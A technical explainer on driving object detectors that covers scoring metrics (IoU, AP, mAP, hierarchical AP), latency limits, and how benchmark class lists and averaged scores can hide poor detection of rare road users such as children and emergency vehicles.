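# Safety-relevant classes in driving perception: per-class accuracy and the cost of adding classes

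## How a driving detector works and how it is scored

An automated driving system uses an object detector to find road users and obstacles in sensor data. The detector takes a camera image, or a scan from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as car, adult or child, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software then tracks the boxes over time, predicts where the objects will go and plans the car's path, so a detection error can affect how the car drives.

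A detector's class list is the set of object types it learns to tell apart. Engineers fix the list before training, and people label examples of each type by hand. A class is common if the training data has many labelled examples of it and rare if it has very few. A merged class is one label that covers several types. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The dataset has labels for 23 classes, but its standard benchmark scores only ten classes. Ma, Peri and colleagues point out in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023) that one of the ten, "pedestrian", is a merged class of adults, children, police officers and construction workers.

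### From a camera frame to a list of boxes

A frame from a front camera, scaled to 640 × 640 pixels for example, first goes through the backbone, the large shared part of the network. The backbone's layers of filters turn pixels into features, which are grids of numbers where each cell describes one patch of the image. Most networks keep several grids, a fine one for small or distant objects and coarser ones for large objects.

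The last few layers, called the detection head, turn these features into boxes and class scores. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact size of this output for a recent member of YOLO, a widely used family of camera detectors. One of the model's two heads makes a prediction at each of 8,400 positions, with four numbers for the box and one score per class. With ten classes, that is 14 numbers per position, or 117,600 per frame. An eleventh class would add 8,400 more, but its effect on running time would have to be measured.

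Most positions show road, sky or buildings, and their scores are close to zero. The detector discards every box whose score falls below a set value, called the confidence threshold. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) treats this threshold as a configuration parameter. An engineer picks it and can change it without retraining the network.

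The score is often a poor estimate of the probability that a box is right. If it were well calibrated, boxes with a score of 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) cites repeated findings that neural networks are over- or under-confident. A score of 0.5 for "child" may therefore carry a different risk of error than the same score for "car".

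Several boxes on the same object usually remain after the threshold. Suppose a child is standing beside a parked van, and three neighbouring positions have each produced a "child" box, with scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next-highest box left. It commonly runs separately for each class, as in the timing tests of *GTR* (2026), a study of efficient detection networks. One object can therefore keep two boxes when two classes look alike. If a fourth box on the same child has the label "adult" and a score of 0.48, it survives, and the final list might contain van 0.91, child 0.62 and adult 0.48, which gives the planner two people instead of one.

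Some newer detectors don't use NMS. YOLO26's default head is trained to output one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes per image. Jocher and colleagues report that the older kind of head, which uses NMS, is typically slightly more accurate but needs more processing afterwards.

### One stage or two, camera or lidar

YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. According to *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Roman, Sirjue and colleagues, 2026), two-stage detectors can place boxes very accurately, but the proposal step adds computation. Which type is more accurate overall depends on the data. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karbouj, Altenbuchner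 and Krüger, 2026) compared an older YOLO model with Faster R-CNN, both trained on cars, pedestrians and trucks. With 2,000 training images, Faster R-CNN had a slightly higher mAP (a measure explained below), at 57.1% against 55.3%. With 5,000 images, YOLO led by 62.6% to 58.9%, although Faster R-CNN remained better at detecting small, distant objects.

Lidar detectors work on a cloud of 3D points. Many arrange the points on a map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and predict 3D boxes there, with positions in metres. The nuScenes lidar is accurate to about 2 cm, but it has only 32 beams, and a small object far away returns very few points. Camera images show colour and texture, which help identify the class, but a single image gives only indirect evidence of distance. Ma and colleagues observe that even people struggle to find a stroller in a lidar point cloud, and that a police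 officer and a construction worker can have much the same shape in lidar data but look quite different in a photograph. Late fusion runs separate detectors on camera and lidar data and combines their outputs to draw on the strengths of both sensors.

### When a detection counts as right

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure of fit on camera images is intersection over union:

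IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area they cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. A detection that matches no real object of its class is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on an object that already has a match. A real object without a match is a false negative (FN). Scoring leaves out true negatives because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi note, an image has endless places where a box should not be.

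If the detector finds a child but labels the child "adult", the scoring records two errors, a false negative for "child" and a false positive for "adult". If the two classes were merged into "pedestrian", the same detection would be a true positive.

From these counts come the three basic rates:

- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of the detector's reports that are right
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real objects that it finds
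- miss rate = 1 − recall, the share that it does not find

The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Seen from above, a person takes up perhaps 0.6 × 0.6 m. If the predicted box is 0.6 m off to one side, it no longer overlaps the true box and the IoU is 0. The same error along the length of a car measuring 4.5 × 1.8 m leaves an IoU of 0.76. Some benchmarks therefore vary the required IoU by class. KITTI, an older driving dataset, requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, according to *CenterNet3D* (2020).

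Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for matching in nuScenes for this reason. Their benchmark measures the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground and repeats the scoring with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced pedestrian box above would fail at 0.5 m and pass at the other three. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that centre distance separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse lidar data often cannot support. The 4 m limit is loose, however. It is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, so a box in the car's path can count as a correct detection of a child on the pavement. Scores from nuScenes and from camera benchmarks are not comparable, even when both are called mAP.

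### Average precision, step by step

Precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) combines them over all thresholds, for each class separately. Suppose a test set contains five children, and the detector returns six "child" boxes. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence score and recalculates precision and recall after each one.

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
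|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Ceccarelli and Montecchi write it as a sum in which each rise in recall is multiplied by the precision at that point. Recall rises by 0.20 at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, which gives

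AP = 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68

The false positives at ranks 3 and 5 add nothing to the score, and they lower the precision of every correct box ranked below them. The detector missed the fifth child, so the last fifth of the recall axis also adds nothing.

AP can therefore never be much higher than the best recall the detector reaches, so comparing the two is a quick way to check published tables. Karbouj and colleagues list Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 58.9% and a recall of 41.6%. Both figures can be correct only if the recall was measured with stricter matching or a higher confidence threshold than the mAP.

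Benchmarks also calculate the area in slightly different ways. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, by Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), describes how PASCAL VOC 2007, an early image benchmark, sampled the curve at 11 evenly spaced recall values, while COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, uses 101. On the toy list, the 11-point method gives 0.71 and the 101-point method 0.69. The nuScenes benchmark ignores the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, so a class whose precision and recall never both reach that level gets an AP of zero, even if the detector found a few objects correctly.

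Mean average precision is the plain mean over all C classes:

mAP = (1/C) × (AP of class 1 + AP of class 2 + … + AP of class C)

The mean gives each class the same weight however many objects it contains, and a good mean can hide a class that the detector hardly ever finds. COCO also averages over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, and nuScenes averages over its four distance limits. The nuScenes leaderboard reports an overall score as well, the nuScenes Detection Score. Half of it comes from mAP and half from errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing).

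### The car runs at one threshold

A detector in a car runs at one confidence threshold, or one per class, so the driver gets only the precision and recall at that point on the curve. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.85 keeps two boxes, both correct, and misses three of the five children. At 0.5, the detector misses two children and raises one false alarm. At 0.25, it misses one child and raises two false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.25 cuts the miss rate from 60% to 20%, but the AP stays at 0.68 because it is computed over the whole curve.

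Two detectors with equal AP can also behave very differently. Oksuz and colleagues construct one that finds half the objects with no false alarms, and another that finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each. Both have an AP of 0.5. AP depends only on the ranking of the boxes, so it can't be used to choose the threshold. The same researchers found that the best threshold varied considerably between detectors and across the 80 COCO classes.

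Benchmark runs typically use a threshold close to zero to trace as much of the curve as possible; Karbouj and colleagues used 0.001. A car could not act on the many low-confidence boxes this lets through. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tested traffic sign recognition on a computer in a moving car, used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents off beaches, chooses its threshold more carefully. It tries many thresholds on validation images, which are separate from the test images, and selects the one with the best F2 score, a combination of precision and recall that gives recall more weight. It then keeps that threshold fixed for the test. Anyone judging a driving detector needs the recall and precision at the threshold the car will use, in addition to AP.

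### What the car's computer allows

Latency is the time from sensor input to finished detections. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of moving driving software to remote servers, allows 100 ms for fast reactions. The usual argument for that figure, given in *Autonomous Driving without a Burden* (2018), is that the quickest human drivers need 100 to 150 ms to act. It is a design target based on human reaction times rather than crash data. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in 100 ms. Detection has to share that time with tracking and planning.

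More cameras leave less time to process each image. A nuScenes car has six cameras, each taking 12 images a second, for a total of 72 images a second. A computer that processes them one after another has just under 14 ms for each.

A network's speed on a desktop machine is a poor guide to its speed on an embedded computer, the small, low-power kind that fits in a car. *AurigaNet* (2026) presents a network for several driving tasks that runs at 217 frames a second on a desktop graphics card and at about 5 on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact Nvidia board. A rival network, YOLOP, was faster on the desktop card (362 frames) but slower on the board (4). Part of the gap between desktop and board arises because the desktop figures cover only the network, while the board figures cover all the processing. Lower numerical precision would typically make either network 1.5 to 2 times faster, which on the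 board is still far short of 72 images a second.

The time can also change from frame to frame. NMS takes longer when there are more candidate boxes, and *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) warns that this makes latency unsteady on small computers. A detector that uses NMS is therefore likely to be slower at a crowded crossing than on an empty road, and its average latency is a poor guide to its worst case. However, removing NMS does not guarantee a faster detector. In *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026), which compared models on fish-farming images, YOLO26 had low post-processing times but the highest total latency of the models tested on a graphics processor, because other steps took longer.

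Memory and computing power are shared too. The Orin NX in *TAPAS* (2026) has 8 GB of memory, shared between its main processor and graphics unit, and has to hold several perception networks at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists 5 trillion operations a second for a low-cost production chip serving a single windscreen camera, and up to 67 trillion for the small Nvidia board it tests. Larger central computers have more capacity, but each task gets only a fraction of it. To reduce the load, several tasks can use the same early layers, an approach Ravi Kumar (2021) develops in *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, but retraining those layers for the detector can then affect the other tasks.

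Power consumption limits how much computing a car can carry. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares an onboard computer drawing about 30 W with a server drawing about 3,000 W. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) reports that each kilowatt of computing without cooling can warm the cabin by up to 10 °C a minute. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) cites an estimate that the computers for automated driving can cut an electric car's range by up to 30%.

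## Deciding which road users get their own class

Every class needs labelled examples and its own tests, so a type of road user should get its own class only if the car has to treat it differently. A car should slow down near a child, give way to an ambulance with flashing lights and stop for a school bus that is letting children off. White and grey vans can share a class because the car should treat them the same way.

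### A procedure based on responses

1. List the responses that the planning software can carry out, such as follow, pass with extra room, slow down early, give way, pull over, or stop and wait.
2. Write down the right response to each type of road user, using local traffic law and the kinds of crash the car must avoid.
3. Put types with the same response in one class, and split a class where the response differs.
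4. If the difference comes from something that changes, such as flashing lights, record it as an attribute (an extra label on the object) instead of a class.
5. Add a catch-all class for solid objects that fit nowhere else.
6. Count the labelled examples of each class. If there are too few for training and testing, collect more, or merge the class for now and record the gap.

The car's response to a road user also includes predicting how it will move. Caesar and colleagues give average speeds in nuScenes of 1.3 m/s for moving pedestrians and 4 m/s for moving bicycles. At those speeds, a pedestrian moves about 2.6 m in two seconds and a cyclist about 8 m, which is enough of a difference to justify separate classes.

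The table applies the first two steps to eight road users. Its entries come from reasoning about what a car would do, so a team should check them against its own planner and local law. The school bus rule, for example, applies mainly in North America.

| Road user | Right response | Harm if missed | Harm if mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | Keep clear, give way at crossings | Car may hit the person | As a child: car slows more than it needs to |
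| Child on foot | Slow down early, expect a sudden run into the road | Car may hit the child | As an adult: car keeps clear but may approach too fast |
| Wheelchair user | As for an adult, with more time to cross | Car may hit the person | As an adult: little. As a fixed obstacle: car expects no movement |
| Cyclist | Pass with extra room, expect higher speed | Car may hit the cyclist | As a pedestrian: car underestimates how far the cyclist will travel |
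| Ambulance, lights flashing | Give way or pull over | Collision, or a delayed ambulance | As a truck: car avoids it but does not give way |
| School bus, lights on | Stop and wait | Car may hit the bus or a child crossing | As a city bus: car may pass while children cross |
| Police officer directing traffic | Follow the hand signals | Car may hit the officer | As an adult: car keeps clear but ignores the signals |
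| Delivery truck | Follow or pass | Collision | As a bus: little |

Based on these entries, cyclists need their own class, but delivery trucks can share one with other large vehicles. Wheelchair users can share a class with adults if the planner gives everyone enough time to cross. Flashing lights and directing traffic are temporary, so they work well as attributes. For example, a police officer walking along the pavement needs no special response from the vehicle.

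The procedure rests on the assumption that a finer class list leads to safer driving. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that fine classes help motion planning, but their experiments measure only detection. A separate "child" class does not improve safety if the planner treats children and adults the same way.

### Missed or mislabelled

When a detector misclassifies an object, the planner still receives its position and size, so the car can brake, whereas a missed object never reaches the planner. Peri and colleagues conclude that labelling a child as an adult is better than not detecting the child. Standard scoring ranks these mistakes the other way, counting a missed child as one error and a child labelled "adult" as two.

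To correct for this, they proposed a second metric based on a family tree of classes. In the tree, children and adults are both pedestrians, and pedestrians and vehicles are both objects. The tester calculates AP for each class three times:

- The first calculation is ordinary AP.
- In the second, the tester ignores a box that lands on a close relative of its class, so an "adult" box on a child is no longer a false positive.
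- The third ignores boxes that land on any labelled object of another class.

If the AP of "child" rises a lot between the first two calculations, many of its false alarms were real people of another type. The child with only an "adult" box still counts as missed in all three calculations, so the metric reduces the penalty but does not remove it. Ma and colleagues use the metric as a diagnostic alongside standard mAP.

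The tree groups classes by type of object, but objects of the same type can require different responses from a car. Ambulances and trucks are both vehicles, so the metric treats confusing them as no worse than confusing a child with an adult. But a car that mistakes an ambulance for a truck may hold its lane and block the ambulance. The same problem arises with a school bus and a city bus. A misclassification is mild only if the response to the predicted class also suits the real object. A team could keep the three-step calculation and replace the tree with groups of classes that share a response.

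The effect of confusing two classes also depends on which one is mistaken for the other. Classifying a child as an adult reduces the safety margin, whereas the reverse mistake only delays the car slightly. A truck mislabelled as an ambulance could make the car pull over for no reason, which is dangerous on a fast road. Testers should therefore count errors in each direction separately.

### Own class, merged class, attribute or catch-all

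A separate class gives the planner the road user's type directly and lets testers measure AP for that type. It can also make the detector miss an object whose class is uncertain. Suppose a detector's output indicates a person with near certainty but leaves the age unclear, with the box scored 0.45 for "child" and 0.45 for "adult". At a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards both and reports no person. How often this happens depends on the network and needs to be measured.

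A merged class avoids that risk and pools the training examples, but its overall accuracy can hide failures on the small groups within it. The nuScenes "pedestrian" class combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers. Only 0.9% of its 220,194 labelled boxes mark children, so a detector that missed every child but found everyone else would have a recall of 99.1%.

The third option is a merged class with an attribute. Detection then depends only on the "pedestrian" score, and the network predicts "child" as an extra output. If that output is wrong, the car still detects a person. Attributes also suit properties that change, such as whether an ambulance's lights are on. In nuScenes, an object keeps one class for the whole recording, but its attributes can differ from frame to frame (Fong, Liong and colleagues, *nuScenes Revisited*, 2025).

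A detector can have high attribute accuracy without recognizing a rare attribute. Caesar and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, and found an attribute error of 0.16 for pedestrians, so it gave the right attribute (sitting or lying down, standing, or moving) to about 84% of those it detected. But around 72% of the pedestrian attributes in the dataset are "moving", so labeling every pedestrian "moving" would be right about 72% of the time. With a "child" attribute, labeling every pedestrian "adult" would be right about 99% of the time and miss every child, so the tester needs precision and recall for "child" itself.

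There is little evidence on flashing emergency lights, the attribute that matters most for ambulances. nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled camera images, includes this attribute. But Fong and colleagues, some of whom helped make the dataset, knew of no study that had trained a network to predict it.

A catch-all class is for objects that the car only has to avoid, such as a fallen mattress or a loose shopping trolley. The label indicates that something solid is there but gives the planner little help in predicting its movement, so the class should exclude people and vehicles where possible. A catch-all detector is also trained on labelled examples and may miss an object unlike any of them. Occupancy prediction is a partial backup. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are filled, so it can mark the space as occupied even if the object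 is misclassified.

### What public datasets do

Public datasets differ widely in how many classes they label and score. Most of the counts below come from *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which compares several datasets. It lists three classes for KITTI, all scored. The figure of eight labelled classes comes from *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Types labelled | Types scored | Children | Emergency vehicles |
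|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 8 | 3 | No separate class | No separate class |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 4 | Part of "pedestrian" | Part of "vehicle" |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | Labelled, then merged into "pedestrian" | Labelled, then left out |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | Part of "pedestrian" | Ambulances in "truck", fire trucks in "large vehicle" |

None of the four benchmarks scores children or emergency vehicles separately, so a supplier's mAP on any of them is not evidence that a detector can recognise either.

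KITTI's labels include van, truck, tram, "person sitting" and a catch-all called "misc", according to the catalogue site Dataset Ninja. The benchmark ranks detectors separately for each class and gives no overall average. Fong and colleagues note that, because of this, most papers compare results only for cars.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, labels boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. According to its *Perception* page, signs have boxes only in the lidar data, which leaves three classes for camera detectors. Waymo also provides two finer lists for segmentation, where the network classifies each pixel or lidar point instead of drawing a box. The lists have 28 and 23 classes, including catch-alls such as "other vehicle", "dynamic" and "undefined". Neither has a class for children or emergency vehicles.

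Caesar and colleagues chose the ten scored classes in nuScenes mainly by number of examples, merging similar types and removing classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. That threshold excluded ambulances, police cars, wheelchairs, strollers, animals and debris. The benchmark also leaves out "pushable or pullable" objects, such as shopping trolleys and bins, even though they have 24,605 boxes. The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a summary sheet that reproduces the official figures. *nuScenes by Motional*, from Scale AI, which labelled the data, has the same number for adults.

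| Type | Labelled boxes | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Part of "pedestrian" |
| Child | 2,066 | Part of "pedestrian" |
| Police car | 638 | Left out |
| Ambulance | 49 | Left out |

These are counts of boxes, and the number of individuals is much smaller. Annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes, so one ambulance can account for about 40 boxes. All 49 ambulance boxes could come from two vehicles, which is far too few to train or test a class.

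Leaving a type of road user out of the class list is riskier than merging it into another class. If ambulances are left out and a detector labels one "truck", the box counts as a false positive because it matches no scored truck, while missing the ambulance carries no penalty. Unless engineers mask ambulances out of the training data, the network also learns to treat them as background. Including them in "truck" would at least train it to detect them as vehicles.

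Argoverse 2 evaluates detectors on 26 object types, each with at least 6,000 boxes, and some of its choices follow the response rule. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* page lists "school bus" separately from other buses and notes that a school bus can control traffic with its stop sign and flashing lights. Stop signs are also separate from other signs. Ambulances, however, share a class with delivery vehicles and garbage trucks, so a detector is not penalized for labeling an ambulance as a truck. Traffic cones and traffic barrels have separate classes, but under the response rule they could share one because both warn drivers of a hazard.

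Some newer datasets have classes for emergency vehicles. *SearchAD* covers 90 rare classes in 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets and is meant for finding rare images to train on. Embacher and colleagues chose the classes based on how they affect driving, how critical they are and what regulations require. Police vehicles, medical vehicles, fire vehicles and active emergency lights each have their own class, but children do not. *Mixed Signals* (2025) puts ambulances, fire trucks and police vehicles in a single "emergency vehicle" class. A single class is enough if the car gives way to all of them in the same way and can detect by other means whether their lights are on.

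Teams that collect their own data can label detailed types and merge them into broader classes later. nuScenes does this with a table that maps labelled types to scored classes. Changing the table takes minutes, while splitting "pedestrian" after labelling means reviewing every person in the dataset.

### Who counts as a child at 60 metres?

Annotators can't see a person's age, and at a distance they may not be able to judge height either. The front camera in nuScenes has a 70° field of view and takes images 1,600 pixels wide. At 60 m, a 1.2 m child is about 23 pixels tall in the image, and a 1.7 m adult about 32. If the detector scales the image down to 640 pixels wide, those heights shrink to about 9 and 13 pixels. The child also looks as tall as the same adult at 85 m, so height in the image is of little use without a good estimate of distance.

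Lidar measures the distance but may not capture the height. Scale AI lists 32 beams spread over 40° from top to bottom for the nuScenes sensor, which puts neighbouring beams about 1.35 m apart at 60 m. A single scan can hit the child with one beam at most and may miss the child altogether. The nuScenes team discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, so failing to detect a child whose box was discarded doesn't lower a detector's score.

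Annotators can label the child when the car is close and carry that label back to earlier frames, which the one-class-per-object rule in nuScenes allows. The label at 60 m is then correct, but the detector may be scored on a distinction that the sensor data doesn't show. Embacher and colleagues instead required objects to be recognisable in every frame, which avoids this problem but removes the distant cases. A third label, "person, age unclear", would keep distant people in the test without forcing annotators to guess.

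The class list should therefore specify the distance at which the car needs each distinction. A car at 50 km/h takes 4.3 seconds to cover 60 m. It can classify a distant figure as a person at first, as long as it recognises a child early enough to slow down. Benchmark ranges may not match that distance. According to the settings in d3d, a software library for driving datasets, nuScenes evaluates detections of pedestrians only up to 40 m and cars up to 50 m, while Argoverse 2 evaluates detections of objects up to 150 m.

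Written definitions matter at close range too. A pickup is a truck in *Mixed Signals* and a regular vehicle in Argoverse 2, so combining the two without relabelling would train a detector on contradictory labels. Embacher and colleagues found "traffic cone", "cone", "cones" and "construction cone" as separate classes in OpenAD, a dataset with automatically generated labels. The dataset described in Fraunhofer IVI's *Annotation details* lists "child" as a category but has no examples of it.

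Even a small error rate can make many of a rare class's labels wrong. For *SearchAD*, annotators spent more than a minute on an average image, reviewers checked each image at least twice, and the labelling company had to keep accuracy above 98%. Even that standard could be too loose for children. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the adults in nuScenes as children, they would add 2,082 false examples to the existing 2,066, and about half of all "child" labels would be wrong. A second person could check every "child" label fairly quickly, but finding children mislabelled as adults is much more work because they are spread among more than 200,000 adult boxes.

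## Finding weak classes behind a good overall score

A detector can score well overall and still fail on the classes that matter most for safety. The overall score can hide a weak class when that class is averaged with stronger ones, merged into a larger one, or left out of the test.

### How much each class counts

mAP is the mean of the per-class APs, so with C classes, a change of x points in one class's AP changes mAP by x/C points. With 18 classes, raising the AP of "child" by 50 points adds 50 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.8 points to mAP. Raising the AP of ten common classes by 5 points each adds the same amount, so a team whose only target is mAP has no reason to improve "child" first.

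Merging usually gives a small group even less weight. The recall of a merged class is the sum of each group's share of the objects times that group's recall:

pooled recall = (share of group 1 × recall of group 1) + (share of group 2 × recall of group 2) + …

Suppose 97% of the people in a test set are adults and 3% are children, and the detector finds 96% of the adults but only 40% of the children. The pooled recall is 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.943. If the detector found 90% of the children instead, the pooled recall would be 0.958. Cutting the child miss rate from 60% to 10% therefore raises pooled recall by only 1.5 percentage points.

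The formula is exact for recall at a fixed threshold. AP cannot be separated exactly by group because the boxes for all groups are ranked together, but large groups dominate it in much the same way.

Classes outside the test, such as emergency vehicles in the ten-class nuScenes benchmark, do not count toward the overall score. Neither do individual objects beyond the distance limit for their class. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, nuScenes stops scoring traffic cones and barriers at 30 m, so missing a barrier at 35 m does not lower the score.

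### Results on 18 classes

LT3D (long-tailed 3D detection) is a benchmark that scores rare classes separately. Peri and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Ma and colleagues have since extended it. They retrain existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes and report AP for each. The benchmark separates adults, children, police officers and construction workers, and restores strollers, debris, emergency vehicles, pushable objects and personal mobility devices, such as scooters. It still has no separate class for wheelchairs or animals, although nuScenes labels both.

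The benchmark also groups the classes by their number of labelled boxes:

- Five common classes have more than 50,000 boxes each: car, adult, truck, barrier and traffic cone.
- Seven medium classes, such as bicycle, bus and construction worker, have between 5,000 and 50,000.
- Six rare classes have fewer than 5,000: child, police officer, stroller, personal mobility device, emergency vehicle and debris.

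The table shows results from the 2026 version of the benchmark. CenterPoint uses only lidar, while the other four detectors use both cameras and lidar. MMLF is Ma and colleagues' own late-fusion method. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses large image models trained on internet data, and is also the source of that detector's figures for adults and children.

| Detector | mAP, all 18 | Common | Medium | Rare | Adult AP | Child AP |
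|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| CMT | 44.4 | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| CCF | 47.1 | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 | not listed | not listed |
| FOMO-3D | 54.6 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 90.7 | 29.8 |
| MMLF | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 89.2 | 32.1 |

The four detectors that use both sensors score within a point of each other on common classes, but their scores on rare classes range from 4.8 to 29.2. The six rare classes contribute only 3.1 of CCF's 47.1 points (6 × 9.2 ÷ 18). If CCF detected none of them, its mAP would still be 44.0, about the same as CMT's.

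CenterPoint has the widest gap in AP between adults and children. On the ten-class benchmark, the same design scores 88.4 AP for the merged class "pedestrian", which doesn't show the problem with children. Its 18-class mAP is also a poor guide, because two changes to the network and its training raised it from 31.2 to 40.4 while child AP stayed at 0.1.

A detector can label some children correctly and still score close to zero, because the nuScenes metric by Caesar and colleagues has a 10% cut-off. An AP of 0.1 out of 100 is therefore not the percentage of children the detector finds, but it still means that the "child" label is useless in practice.

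FOMO-3D and MMLF outperform CCF partly because they use extra training data. FOMO-3D uses an image model trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs, and it is too slow to run in real time. Extra training data for the camera detector raised MMLF's rare-class score from 16.9 to 23.5. Ma and colleagues also tuned the fusion settings for each class on a validation set. If they also used those scenes for the final scores, the rare-class results are probably a little too high.

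Even a group average can hide a weak class. DeepInteraction, another detector that uses both sensors, has an average AP of 7.9 on the rare classes. Most of that comes from strollers, at 30.9. The other five classes average 3.4, and police officers are at 0.0.

### Choosing a detector by its mAP

A small change in mAP can hide a large change in the rare-class score. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector on the same 18 classes. It replaced some of the detector's layers with several small "expert" networks and a router that assigns each object to some of them. With a plain router, mAP fell from 27.0 to 26.4, but the rare-class score fell from 3.2 to 0.3.

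Weighting each group's change by its number of classes shows how much it contributed to the change in the overall score. The rare classes lowered mAP by about 1.0 point and the common classes by 0.5, while the medium classes raised it by 0.9. A developer who saw only the overall score would have recorded a loss of 0.6 points and might have accepted it.

Vo and colleagues then used the class names to guide the router and added further training signals, which raised the rare-class score to 6.0. They also compared different numbers of experts. Four experts, with two active for each object, gave the highest mAP, 29.6, and the researchers kept that version. Eight experts with one active lowered mAP to 28.2 but scored 8.6 on rare classes instead of 6.0. A team that cares most about rare road users might choose the version with eight, after checking which of the six classes had improved.

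A higher overall score can also hide weaker accuracy on rare classes when a buyer compares finished detectors. CMT has a higher mAP than the lidar detector BEVFusion-L (44.4 against 42.5) but scores only 4.8 on the rare classes, against 10.6 for BEVFusion-L. The nuScenes Detection Score also ranks CenterPoint (54.9) slightly above TransFusion (53.9), although TransFusion scores almost three times as high on rare classes.

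### Hierarchical AP, step by step

A low AP for "child" can mean that the detector misses children, labels them as something else, or labels other things as "child". Hierarchical AP, the metric based on a tree of classes, helps identify the last of these errors.

Suppose a test set contains five children and the detector returns six "child" boxes. Four are correct, one is on an adult and one is on a rubbish bin, which is also a labelled object. The fifth child has only an "adult" box. The table shows how each box counts in the metric's three calculations.

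| Score | Box is on | Step 1: ordinary AP | Step 2: ignore boxes on close relatives | Step 3: ignore boxes on any other labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Child | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.90 | Child | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.80 | Adult | False positive | Ignored | Ignored |
| 0.60 | Child | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.40 | Bin | False positive | False positive | Ignored |
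| 0.30 | Child | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| | **AP** | **0.68** | **0.76** | **0.80** |

In step 2, the precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, so AP is 0.20 × 3.8 = 0.76. In step 3, the precision is 1 at all four, so AP is 0.80. A "child" box on a bush would be a false positive in every step, because nobody has labelled the bush. Published tables call the three steps LCA=0, LCA=1 and LCA=2, after the "least common ancestor" of two classes in the tree.

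AP can't rise above 0.80 here because the fifth child has only an "adult" box and still counts as missed. A detector that labeled every child an adult would have a child AP of zero in all three steps, the same as a detector that found no children.

Published results show how much this varies between detectors:

| Detector | Child AP, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
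| CMT | 4.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| TransFusion with camera filtering | 4.0 | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| MMLF | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |

The TransFusion figures come from Peri and colleagues, who used a camera detector to remove doubtful boxes. Child AP rises by 21 points in step 2, so many of the false "child" boxes were on objects from closely related classes in the tree, such as adults. This detector has a slightly lower ordinary AP for children than CMT, but it labels real children correctly far more often than that score suggests.

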